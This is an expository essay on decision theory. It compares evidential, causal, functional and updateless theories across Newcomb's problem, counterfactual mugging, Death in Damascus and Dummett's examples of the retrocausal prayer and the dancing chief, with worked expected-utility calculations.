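# Can a choice influence evidence already observed, or what the news reports? Nine cases in decision theory

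## What it means to influence evidence that already exists

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know what her options will lead to. Theorists represent her beliefs as probabilities and her preferences as utilities, and a particular decision theory is a rule for choosing based on them. The rival rules agree about most everyday choices, but they disagree when an act is evidence of something it cannot cause. The philosopher Robert Nozick made that conflict famous in 1969 with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already filled a sealed box or left it empty, based on a forecast of what the agent will do.

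In these cases, the relevant fact is settled before the agent acts: a predictor has made a forecast, a ship has sunk, or a newspaper has been printed. Sometimes the agent has also observed that fact. The question is whether she should choose as if her choice had some bearing on it. The natural answer is no, and causal decision theory (CDT) mostly gives the same answer. Evidential decision theory (EDT), functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) each give a different answer in at least some cases.

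This disagreement is mainly about which hypothetical situations an agent should compare when she weighs her options. Little of it is about physics. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that introduced FDT, insist that their ideal agent does not believe that any signal travels backwards in time. Loose vocabulary has made the disagreement harder to follow. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors still use different notations and leave key concepts undefined, so the definitions come first here.

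### Three kinds of dependence

A probability, here, is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The probability of a state S conditional on an act A is

P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A).

The fraction is the weight of the possibilities in which the agent does A and S is true, divided by the weight of all the possibilities in which the agent does A. It is undefined if P(A) is 0.

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The result depends on which probabilities are used. A student in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. Suppose passing is worth 100, studying costs 10, and his chance of passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility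 of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying has 0.3 × 100 = 30. His mistake was to use the same chance of passing for both options, which makes not studying come out ahead by exactly 10, whatever that chance is.

The student's result depends *causally* on his studying. *Evidential* dependence is weaker. It requires only that the probability of one thing differ according to whether another is true, whatever the reason. The encyclopedia's example is a coin of unknown bias, equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. Before any toss, the probability that the second toss lands heads is 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, that probability rises to 0.68, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

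*Logical* dependence holds between two events that both depend on the output of the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares, who call it "subjunctive dependence", give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly certain that the other shows it too. Neither calculator affects the other, but their displays match because both compute the same sum. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if the first one's owner had bought a green one instead.

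Someone who knows of a causal or logical link between two events will usually also find them evidentially dependent. But events can be evidentially dependent without either kind of link, and most of the disagreement between the theories is about how to treat those cases.

### How the four theories weigh an act

An example from Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* illustrates all of them. An agent may take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty. Yesterday someone predicted her choice and put $100 in each box if the prediction was Lefty, or $10 in each if it was Righty. She is certain that the prediction is accurate.

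**EDT** ranks acts by

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O).

Here A is the act, O is a possible outcome, u(O) is its utility, and Σ means summing over all possible outcomes. If the agent has made an observation x, the probability becomes P(O | A & x). She is sure to get $100 given that she takes Lefty, and $10 given that she takes Righty. So V(Lefty) = 100 and V(Righty) = 10, and EDT requires her to take Lefty.

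**CDT** ranks acts by

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K & A).

Each K is a full description of everything the agent's act cannot cause, including what would lead to what. The term u(K & A) is the utility of doing A if K is true. If K and A don't settle the outcome, u(K & A) is an average, Σ P(C | K & A) × u(C & K & A), where C ranges over the things the act can affect. In the example, K is the sum already in the boxes. If p is the probability that they hold $100, each box has an expected utility of 100p + 10(1 − p), so the agent has no reason to prefer either. As she notices herself leaning towards Lefty, p may rise, but this raises the expected utility of both boxes equally.

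Gallow shows in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that these two rules differ only in one set of weights. If we split EDT's sum by the same descriptions K, it becomes Σ P(K | A) × u(K & A), and CDT replaces P(K | A) with P(K). Sjölander offers a way to picture the difference with a population of smokers and non-smokers. EDT's quantity corresponds to the average utility among the people who in fact smoke, and CDT's corresponds to the average utility there would be if an outside intervention made everybody smoke.

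**FDT** ranks acts by

F(A) = Σ P(O | do(FDT(P, G, x) = A)) × u(O).

The symbol "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting a variable to a chosen value by hand, recomputing whatever depends on it, and leaving the rest alone. A common way of writing CDT applies this operation to the agent's bodily act and conditions on what she has seen, giving P(O | do(Act = A), x). FDT applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure when run on her probabilities P, her observation x, and a graph G of what depends on what, including logical links. Setting the output therefore sets it everywhere the procedure runs, for instance in a predictor's model of her.

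FDT's recommendation about Lefty and Righty therefore depends on how the predictor made the prediction, which Gallow's story leaves open. If the predictor modelled the agent's reasoning, setting the output to Lefty puts $100 in the boxes and setting it to Righty puts $10 there, so FDT gives the same recommendation as EDT. If the predictor used her handedness, which is only correlated with the choice, no arrow in G leads from her procedure to the prediction, so FDT is indifferent, as CDT is.

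The weak point is G. A given function has only one output on a given input, so an FDT agent who imagines a different output is imagining a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfying account of how to reason from such a supposition, and they call finding the structure of these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) write in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that nobody can yet describe, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn the logical links from observation and experiment. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why FDT needs the impossible supposition, when "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" is an ordinary claim that could be true or false.

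**UDT** does not rank acts in the first place. It ranks policies, that is, rules f that fix an act for each observation the agent might make:

W(f) = Σ P(h | f) × u(h).

Here h runs over complete histories of the world, and P is the agent's prior, the probabilities she had before observing anything. She finds the policy with the highest W and does what it prescribes for the observation she has made. The forum LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* (UDT) describes the result as "the best mapping from observations to actions". Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), but his first version chose only the output for the input at hand. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes both that version and Dai's repair, which chooses the whole mapping before considering any input. In McAllister's notation, a "mathematical intuition" function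 supplies the probability of each history given a policy, but neither he nor Dai explains how that function works. With Lefty and Righty, there is nothing to observe, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act, and a UDT agent whose reasoning the predictor has modelled takes Lefty.

Despite its name, updateless decision theory (UDT) lets an agent respond to what she sees. In one of Dai's examples, an agent must predict each ball drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. The policy with the best average score gives red a probability of one half on the first draw and, if that ball is red, four ninths on the second. Ordinary updating produces the same probabilities, but the UDT agent reaches them by asking which responses to which draws do best overall.

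### Two meanings of "news"

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gave EDT its classic form. Jeffrey held that preferring an act amounts to preferring it as a news item, "for you make the news" (quoted in Gallow). News in this sense is what the agent would learn about the world on hearing that she had performed the act. An act A is good news if P(O | A), the probability of outcome O given A, is high for outcomes she likes. David Lewis used "news" in the same sense when he objected that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news", that is, choosing an act because it is a good sign of something it cannot cause.

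News in the everyday sense is press coverage, and a government that pressures an editor to change tomorrow's front page is managing the news by ordinary causal means. Both senses of "news" can apply to the same case. Suppose a reporter, using a reliable forecast, has already filed a story on whether the mayor will keep a promise. Keeping the promise is then good news, in Jeffrey's sense, about what the newspaper contains, even if the paper went to press the night before.

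Managing the news in Jeffrey's sense also differs from self-deception. If someone dreads an election result and throws the newspaper away unread, her own probability of a victory does not rise, because she knows why she did not read it. EDT's probabilities reflect everything the agent knows, including her reasons for acting.

### What an observation fixes

Now let the agent look. Write E for what she has observed, and suppose she updates, so that P(E) = 1. Then the probability of not-E is 0. The combination "not-E and A" cannot be more probable than not-E alone, so it has probability 0 too, and all of A's probability lies in cases where E holds: P(E & A) = P(A). Dividing by P(A) gives

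P(E | A) = 1, for every act A with P(A) > 0.

An EDT agent who has updated on E is therefore equally certain of it whichever act she considers, so no act can be good or bad news about it. This is why EDT gives an agent no reason to try to influence a fact she has plainly seen.

The result is exact only when the agent is certain of E. If she keeps a small doubt, so that P(E) = 1 − ε, we can conclude only that P(not-E | A) is at most ε / P(A). With a doubt of one in a thousand and an act to which she gives a probability of one half, that bound is 0.2%. If she thinks herself only 1% likely to perform the act, the bound rises to 10%. If the act is less likely than the doubt, the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out, so learning that she had performed a very unlikely act could make her seriously doubt E.

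The result is also limited to E and doesn't cover whatever explains E. Suppose a woman has a rash. She can see it, so its probability is 1 whatever she does. The cause is either a harmless allergy or an infection that also makes people restless. Suppose that 80% of rash sufferers who go out for an evening walk have the infection, against 20% of those who stay in. If she uses those figures, walking is evidence that she has the infection, even though it doesn't change the probability of the rash. If the infection is worth −1,000 and the walk is worth 10, EDT assigns walking an expected value of 10 − 800 = −790 and staying in −200, so it favors staying in. CDT uses the same probability of infection for both options, so it favors walking by 10.

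Some defenders of EDT would object that she can feel her own restlessness, and that once she has counted this feeling as evidence, the walk gives her no further evidence. Gallow accepts that inner evidence can sometimes have this effect, but not that it always will, since people do not always have access to their own beliefs and desires, or know how these will produce a choice. The defense therefore depends on how much the agent knows about herself, and we can stipulate a case in which she knows too little.

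### How a theory can leave the observation open

The derivation assumes that the agent has already updated on E, assigns E a probability of exactly 1, and evaluates acts by conditioning on them. A theory on which choice bears on observed evidence must reject at least one of these assumptions.

*Declining to update.* A UDT agent evaluates policies by her prior, in which E was still uncertain, so P(E | f) can differ from one policy to the next. It differs only if the policy and the observation are linked, and they may not be. In a case that Dai models, known as counterfactual mugging, an agent holding $100 sees a fair coin land heads, and a predictor asks her for the money. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have paid her $10,000 if it expected her to hand over the $100 on heads. With an accurate predictor, the policy of paying leaves her with an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100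 = $5,050, and the policy of refusing leaves her with $100. So UDT has her pay, although nothing she does has any bearing on the coin. The standing objection to UDT is that she pays for the sake of a branch of history that she knows is not hers.

FDT treats the observation as logically dependent on the agent's procedure. In its formula, the observation x is part of the name of the variable the agent sets, and she never conditions on it. What she sees determines which output she is choosing, but it doesn't rule out the possibilities in which she saw something else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the consequence that an agent should consider the possibility that she might have observed something different if she had acted differently.

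Logical dependence alone would not produce this result. The derivation above holds for any probability function, including one the agent has reached by an intervention, so if she then conditioned on E, its probability would return to 1. MacDermott and colleagues separate logical dependence from the refusal to update. They define an "updateful" FDT that keeps the logical links but conditions on what the agent has seen. In a version of Newcomb's problem with open boxes, it recommends the same act as CDT, while an updateless CDT with no special logical links recommends the same act as FDT. I think this is good evidence that the refusal to update explains most of the difference between FDT and CDT in such cases, though FDT and updateless CDT both still need the prediction to depend on the agent's policy in some way.

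*Doubting the observation.* An agent may suspect that she has read a misprint, that she is hallucinating, or that she is a simulation a predictor is running to find out what the real agent will do. Then P(E) is below 1 and the ceiling of ε / P(A) applies. This reasoning requires no new decision theory. Even a CDT agent can use it, because if she is the simulation, her act causes the prediction.

*Allowing the act to cause the observation.* If an oracle or a time traveler reports what the agent will do, the later act is one of the causes of the earlier report. Gallow uses "foreknowledge" only for beliefs formed in this way. In these cases, it matters which version of CDT one uses. In the formula above, u(K & A) is an average weighted by conditional probabilities, so if the agent is certain of the report, the report keeps probability 1 whichever act is evaluated. Gallow instead uses a function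 that takes an act and a possible world and returns the probabilities of what would happen if the agent performed the act there. For a world that contains the report, this function can give positive probability to worlds that lack it. An agent can therefore be certain that the report exists and also think that it would not have existed if she had acted differently.

### Settling a fact without changing it

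There is one history, which includes both yesterday's contents and today's choice, and if the agent takes Lefty, then the boxes held $100 all along. This claim is weaker than saying that the agent can change the past. To change a fact, in the ordinary sense, is to make it different from how it was before, as when someone fills an empty glass. Nobody can do that to a fact about a particular time. If the boxes held $10 at noon yesterday, no act today can make it the case that they held $100 then, and no theory discussed here implies otherwise.

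The same goes for a fact she has seen. Suppose the link between her policy and the observation is perfect. If her policy is to respond to E with an act that E's existence rules out, she never sees E, so she never watches it vanish. Her policy influences whether she sees E in the first place.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and deny that it amounts to control. By taking Lefty, the agent *finds out* that there is $100 in the boxes. According to Gallow, the agent controls what it is rational for her to believe about the money, and mistakes this for control over the money.

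Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT also relies on impossible suppositions. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can perform only one act, and she deliberates by imagining others that the past and the laws of nature exclude. If that is harmless, they argue, so is imagining a different output of one's decision function. This seems to answer the charge that FDT is peculiar in this respect. It does not address the causal theorist's main reason for drawing the line where she does, which is that her act affects the glass in her hand but not yesterday's boxes.

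Determinism makes even that distinction hard to maintain. Schwarz discusses cases in which an agent bets on the state of the world long ago, and cites Cian Dorr's argument that in a deterministic world the past depends counterfactually on the present, so if the agent had raised her hand, the distant past would have been slightly different. Some of CDT's founders stated the theory in terms of what *would* be so if the agent acted. If Dorr is right, CDT stated this way treats parts of the past as dependent on the agent's choice.

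## A sealed box whose contents a friend can see

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined her. If it expected her to take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside, and if it expected her to take both, it left that box empty. It can't change the contents now. She knows all this, and she knows that the predictor correctly predicts 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

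EDT weighs each act by what it indicates about the contents:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by $979,000. For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends two-boxing. If the predictor works by modelling the agent's reasoning, FDT and UDT give the same figures as EDT.

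The theories disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. If its accuracy is R, EDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000R and two-boxing at 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R). One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be barely better than a coin toss.

Nozick, who favored two-boxing, presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would still take only one. At these stakes, anyone who one-boxes at 99% but not at 60% is following neither theory, since EDT recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05% and CDT never recommends it.

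Nozick found that people split almost evenly, with "large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 31% favored two boxes and 21% favored one. Most of the others said they were undecided or did not know the problem well enough. In the 2020 survey, 39.0% favored two boxes and 31.2% favored one.

Each side's argument leaves out a premise. The two-boxer reasons that the opaque box is either full or empty, and that taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either case. The student who decided not to study reasoned the same way about passing and failing. To avoid his mistake, we have to restrict dominance reasoning to states that are independent of the act. Causal theorists require causal independence, which rules out the student's argument but not the two-boxer's. Evidential theorists require evidential independence, which rules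 out both. Choosing between these restrictions therefore already means choosing between CDT and EDT. The one-boxer's calculation, in turn, assumes without argument that the probability of a full box *given* one-boxing is the right weight to use.

### What the friend would advise

Nozick strengthened the case for two-boxing by supposing that the opaque box has an open back and that a friend of the agent sits behind it. The friend can see whether the million is there but may not speak. So someone other than the agent has observed the evidence about the prediction.

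The friend wants the agent to leave with as much money as possible, so she hopes the agent will take both boxes whatever the sealed box contains. If it holds the million, the agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent can work this out, so she knows what her friend would advise without hearing it. Two-boxers think it would be perverse to reject the known advice of someone who shares her interests and has strictly more information.

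A friend who accepted EDT would give the same advice. She has seen the contents, so the agent's choice gives her no evidence about them. Whatever she sees, EDT applied to her probabilities favors two-boxing by $1,000, just as CDT does, yet applied to the agent's probabilities it favors one-boxing.

Two-boxing gains $1,000 whether the box is full or empty, so it comes out $1,000 ahead in any average that uses the same weights for both choices. EDT can still favor one-boxing because it uses different weights for each choice. It gives a full box a weight of 0.99 when it evaluates one-boxing and 0.01 when it evaluates two-boxing. That difference of 0.98 is worth $980,000, far more than the $1,000 gained by two-boxing.

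In a reply that Neal quotes, Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, argues that the agent's act is a symptom of the box's contents only until she learns what they are. She therefore faces two different problems, before and after, and can consistently answer them differently. Ahmed adds that anyone who dismisses this change as irrelevant because the causal facts are the same has assumed that EDT is false. A one-boxer can also point out that most agents who would follow the friend's advice have friends looking into empty boxes. The two-boxer will agree, but say that the agent can now do nothing about what is in her box.

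Ahmed's reply makes EDT consistent but has odd results if the agent can buy the information. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a $500 genetic test that reveals the trait behind the prediction, and therefore what is in the box. Suppose the agent is unexpectedly offered this test after the predictor has filled the boxes. Pollock and Neal both think she should keep her $500, because she would take both boxes whatever she learned.

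EDT's answer depends on what buying the test would indicate. If 99% of the people who would buy it have full boxes, then buying it and taking both boxes is worth 990,000 + 1,000 − 500 = $990,500. That beats one-boxing without the test, so she should pay for information she already knows won't change which boxes she takes. If only half of them have full boxes, the plan is worth $500,500, and she should turn the test down even if it is free.

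### Managing the news

In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news." In Newcomb's problem, the charge is that EDT has the agent give up $1,000 for the good news that the opaque box is probably full.

In Gallow's version, the sure prize is larger and the prediction is less reliable. A game show contestant faces two doors, one with $10,000 behind it and the other with either $1,000,000 or nothing. The producers used bots to analyze her social media accounts and predict whether she would open both doors, and the bots are right 51% of the time. EDT values opening only the uncertain door at $510,000 and opening both at $500,000. So it recommends giving up a sure $10,000 because doing so is slight evidence that the bots predicted she would.

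A defender of EDT can accept all of this and deny only that it is irrational. The charge of irrationality succeeds only if good news about something the agent can't cause gives her no reason to act, and the defender rejects that premise. Gallow's example doesn't refute the defender's position, though it may make it harder to believe.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers, in turn, ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so clever. In one example, 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

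| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get nothing | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped found CDT, answered in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behavior and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis gave much the same answer in his 1981 paper *"Why Ain'cha Rich?"*, saying that the riches were reserved for the irrational. Most two-boxers never had a million dollars available to them, and they took the larger of the two sums that were.

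James Joyce developed this reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). His two-boxer admits that she would like to have been the sort of person for whom the predictor leaves a million. But she envies the one-boxer's options, not the one-boxer's choice, because with those options she would have taken the extra $1,000 as well. On this view, the question about riches shifts the subject from which act is best in the agent's situation to which kind of person it pays to be.

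The table supports both sides. One-boxers have far higher average winnings, but among people whose boxes have the same contents, two-boxers are always $1,000 better off. Which comparison is fair depends on whether the contents count as part of the agent's situation. Joyce assumes they do, because the agent can't cause them. The one-boxer compares the overall averages, which assumes the contents don't count. Lewis's phrase is the least useful in an argument, because in it he calls one-boxing irrational, which can persuade only people who already agree.

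Neal has a variant that separates EDT from the argument about riches. In his "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population. The agent knows that either 80% or 20% of its members take one box. In the first case, the predictor fills everyone's opaque box, and in the second it fills nobody's. Suppose that she thinks the two cases equally likely and regards herself as a typical member. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do the same is

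(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT then values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But the opaque box is either full for everyone in the population or empty for everyone, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. A defender of EDT could still compare this population with one where most people choose differently, but she cannot point to richer one-boxers among the people who faced the same prediction. EDT still recommends one-boxing here, but someone who one-boxes in the original problem only because one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers no longer has that reason.

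### News about the world and news about the act

Gallow accepts Lewis's charge but thinks that CDT overcorrects by ignoring all the news an act carries. An act can be evidence of how good things already are, and he agrees that this should not count. It can also be evidence of how much better or worse the act makes things than the alternative would, and he thinks that this should. For a choice between acts A and B, his revised theory calculates

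I(A, B) = Σ P(K | A) × [u(K & A) − u(K & B)],

where K again describes everything the act can't cause. This is how much better than B the agent would expect A to be, once she learned that she had chosen A. She works out I(B, A) in the same way and chooses the act with the higher figure.

In Newcomb's problem, the million appears in both terms inside the brackets and cancels. Two-boxing scores +1,000 and one-boxing scores −1,000, however accurate the predictor is, so the revised theory recommends taking both boxes.

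The revision makes a difference in a case like Death in Damascus. The agent must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted she would choose. He is right 90% of the time if she goes to Damascus and 60% of the time if she goes to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 and death 0. CDT favors Aleppo if she thinks she is less than 80% likely to go there, and Damascus if she thinks the chance is higher. So once she settles on either city, CDT favors the other.

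On Gallow's theory, Aleppo scores 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2 and Damascus scores 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 10 = −8. She should go to Aleppo, and this advice does not change as she makes up her mind. Death's location matters here because it determines which city would have been better. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxing is better by the same amount whatever the predictor did.

The theory has a drawback, which Gallow accepts. In a case he takes from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, the agent points at a black box or a white one and receives what is in it. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose. It is always right about people who point with their left hand, but only half the time about people who point with their right, and using the right hand costs a small fee. Gallow's theory recommends the right hand, even though, whatever the boxes contain, pointing at the same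 box with the left hand would get her the same contents without the fee.

The agent knows that a friend who could see into these boxes would always advise using the left hand, but she doesn't know which box the friend would pick. That may be why ignoring the friend seems more reasonable here than in Newcomb's problem. But if it is sometimes rational to do what a better-informed friend would certainly advise against, the friend's advice alone can't prove that one-boxing is a mistake. This doesn't undermine Gallow's own case for two-boxing, which rests on the distinction between the two kinds of news.

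### Whether the agent's theory affects the prediction

To say that one decision theory does better than another, we need a standard of success. Sjölander proposes asking which theory a policymaker would make everyone in a population follow to get the highest average winnings. In his model of Newcomb's problem, a person's background may influence both her decision theory and the prediction. Her decision theory may also influence the prediction, but her act does not.

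Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a "both boxes" prediction if the policymaker imposes CDT instead of EDT. Under CDT, everyone collects the extra $1,000, but the average contents of the opaque box fall by 1,000,000Δ. CDT therefore does better if

Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001.

The predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. Suppose the predictor looks only at age and sex, and is right 99% of the time because these correlate with how people choose. If the policymaker changes everyone's decision theory, their age and sex stay the same, and so do the predictions. Δ is then 0, and a population of CDT followers ends up $1,000 per person richer than a population of EDT followers. Now suppose the predictor can detect how people reason, so that switching them from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a "both boxes" prediction from 1% to 99%. Δ is then 0.98, and the EDT population ends up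 $979,000 per person richer. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the correlation between act and prediction is strong enough, so its recommendation is the same in both cases.

Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they prescribe the same act. On that assumption, whatever holds for EDT also holds for any theory that always one-boxes, including FDT in cases where the predictor models the agent.

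A causal theorist can accept all of this. If the policymaker imposes a theory before the prediction and the theory affects the prediction, that is an ordinary causal effect, and CDT would favor imposing a one-boxing theory. But the agent in front of the boxes is choosing what to take, and in Sjölander's model taking both still adds $1,000 to whatever she would otherwise get. His condition specifies exactly when one-boxers as a group have the better theory to follow, but Joyce could still object that this changes the subject.

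### How the predictor could be right

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people argue about the predictor without asking how it works. Without any new technology, a predictor could sort people into categories by ordinary attributes, then test a sample from each by convincing them that they are already playing against a reliable predictor. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. With some randomization, the predictor can be right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% above which EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

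A little experimental evidence suggests that this could work. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. No such program existed, and 65% of the participants took one box. Afterwards, the researchers found a simple rule based on those answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people.

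The theories conflict only if the agent doesn't know too much about how the predictor makes the prediction. Suppose she is a philosophy student, the predictor asked her only whether she was one, and she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT also recommends two-boxing. Neal calculates that if she doesn't know which category she is in, and has no other relevant evidence, her choice keeps its full weight as evidence.

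Neal recommends taking both boxes when the prediction is based on categories. He starts with a case in which a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Almost everyone agrees that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. Defenders of EDT can agree too, because the smoker's desire is already evidence of the lesion and smoking adds none. Neal then supposes that the lesion works by inclining people towards one decision rule instead of another. People now have no craving as evidence of the lesion, so EDT appears to recommend not smoking. He thinks smoking is still the right choice, because it doesn't affect who has the lesion.

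The shared influences behind the predictor's categories are more complicated, but Neal treats them the same way. He argues that if the agent knew exactly how they linked her choice to the prediction, she should take both boxes. This holds for every possible set of links, so she should also take both when she doesn't know which set is real. This is the friend's argument with a hidden causal history in place of the hidden money, and Ahmed's reply applies equally well. Neal's more original contribution is to show that the problem does not require a mysterious predictor.

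For accuracy close to 100%, say 99.99%, he thinks that the predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. Suppose that she gives each possibility a probability of one half and, even if she is the simulation, wants the real person to get the money. One-boxing loses $1,000 if she is real and causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000 if she is simulated. CDT therefore favors one-boxing by

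0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

If she wouldn't care about the real person, CDT goes back to recommending two-boxing.

On Neal's account, CDT and FDT agree in both of his scenarios. Both recommend two-boxing when the predictor uses categories that are only correlated with the choice, and one-boxing when it runs a conscious simulation. They still disagree if the predictor runs an accurate model that is not conscious. The agent then knows she is not the model, so Neal would have her take both boxes. FDT would have her take one, because the model computes the same decision as she does.

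The friend's advice is also unpersuasive if the agent might be a conscious simulation. The advice depends on the predictor having already filled the box or left it empty, and the predictor has done neither while the simulation is still running.

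## A prayer after a shipwreck has been reported

A father hears on the radio that his son's ship sank in the Atlantic two hours ago and that there were only a few survivors. He immediately prays that his son was among them. *Bringing About the Past* (Dummett, 1964) uses this example to ask whether anyone can sensibly do one thing so that another will already have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation*, philosophers paid the question little attention until Michael Dummett and Antony Flew began debating it in the mid-1950s. The father already has part of the news, and the rest may arrive while he is praying, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem learns nothing about the box before she chooses.

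Dummett had heard that orthodox Jewish theologians consider such a prayer blasphemous. If the son has drowned, they say, the father is asking God to make him not have drowned, which is logically impossible. Dummett thinks this misdescribes the request. A father who prays for a safe crossing before the ship sails is asking God to protect his son when the time comes, not to make what is going to happen not be going to happen. Likewise, the prayer after the wreck asks God to have saved the son at the time of the disaster. God could have granted it, because a God who knows the future knew two hours ago that the prayer was coming.

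Dummett adds that the same rationale would apply if a human being had foreknowledge. One person could act in order for another to have known about the act in advance and responded to it.

If the announcer had instead read out a list of survivors that did not include the son, and the father did not suspect a mistake, his prayer would be a request to change what had happened.

### The fatalist in the air raid

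Someone might tell the father that his prayer is pointless. If his son has drowned, the prayer can't help, and if his son is alive, the prayer is unnecessary. Dummett compares this with an argument popular in London during the bombing. Either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't. If it is, your precautions will fail, and if it isn't, they are unnecessary, so you may as well stay out of the shelter.

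Dummett assumes that nobody wants to accept the second argument, and looks for the faulty step. The fatalist infers "if you take no precautions, you will not be killed" from "you will not be killed." Dummett allows this on a weak reading of "if," on which a conditional is true whenever its first half is false or its second half is true. But on that reading, "if you take no precautions, you will be killed" is also true for someone who does take precautions, because its first half is false. So the fatalist's conditional does not show that the precautions made no difference.

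The father can give the same reply, since the two arguments differ only in tense. The reply removes an objection to praying but gives him no reason to think that prayer helps. For that, he needs his belief in a God who foresaw his prayer.

### The chief who keeps dancing

Dummett's second example does not involve God. Every second year, a tribe sends its young men to hunt lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to return, and observers who go with them then tell the chief whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is already over.

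Dummett grants the chief his belief in magic and asks whether the last two days of dancing involve some further absurdity. The chief has evidence that those two days matter. An earlier chief danced for only four days, with disastrous results. The present chief has twice fallen ill after four days, and both times the young men turned out to have behaved badly.

A skeptic can propose a test in which the chief dances after the observers have reported cowardice. The chief could refuse because, he says, dancing works only if he does not know the outcome. Dummett rules this reply out because it would make the chief's idea of causation too unlike ours to teach us anything. If the chief accepts, there are four possible results.

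| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| His limbs will not move | Bravery seems to make the dance possible, so he is finding out how the men behaved, not affecting it |
| He dances, and the report was true | Dancing does not guarantee bravery, but it may still make bravery more likely |
| A snakebite or an enemy attack stops him | Little, unless such accidents are more common after bad reports than at other times |
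| He dances, and then learns that the observers lied | The case fits his belief that dancing goes with bravery |

The chief began with two beliefs, and the test brings out a third that most people take for granted:

1. His dancing makes it more probable that the young men were brave.
2. He can dance or not, as he chooses.
3. He can find out whether they were brave independently of whether he intends to dance.

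Dummett argues that a suitable series of trials would force the chief to give up at least one of these beliefs. Suppose the chief danced only after bad reports. If he always managed to dance and the reports were reliable, he would soon find that dancing went with cowardice, contrary to the first belief. He can keep the first two beliefs only if the bad reports often prove false when he dances. But then he has to consider whether he is going to dance when deciding whether to trust a report.

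Most people would give up one of the first two beliefs, but Dummett knows of no argument that would compel someone to do this rather than give up the third. He also thinks the third belief makes the past seem different from the future. We assume that we could in principle learn about any past event independently of our present intentions, but we do not assume this about many future events.

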